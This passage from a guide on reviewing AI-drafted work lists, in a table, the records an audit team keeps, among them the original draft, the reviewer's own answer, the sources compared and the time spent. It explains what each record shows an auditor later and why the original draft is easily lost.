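An auditor who opens a file six months later needs more than a name and an approval date. The table lists what to keep and what an auditor can learn from each item.

| Record | Use in an audit |
|---|---|
| The AI's original draft, the request, and the model version | Measuring the error rate before review and after updates |
| Why the draft was in the review queue, and its chance of selection | Estimating errors among drafts that nobody reviewed |
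| The reviewer's own answer before seeing the AI's, if they gave one | Finding cases where the AI changed a correct answer |
| The sources and lines the reviewer compared | Telling an error they never looked for from one they looked at and missed |
| Any rating, explanation or AI check on the screen | Finding out whether an aid misled the reviewer |
| The decision, corrections, reasons and overruled objections | Counting false alarms and tracing responsibility |
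| Time available, time spent and later rework | Judging whether the check was long enough |

For the briefing, the analyst might write "revenue: income statement, page 4, three-month column" rather than just "checked against filing". If the figure later proves wrong, the more specific note lets the auditor open that page and see whether the analyst misread it or the filing has changed.

Software can collect most of these items automatically, which leaves reviewers more time for checking. Five minutes of notes would add 15% to a 34-minute review. Teams most easily lose the original draft, because the corrected version replaces it. Without it, an auditor can't tell whether a briefing is free of errors because the reviewer corrected them or because the AI made none.
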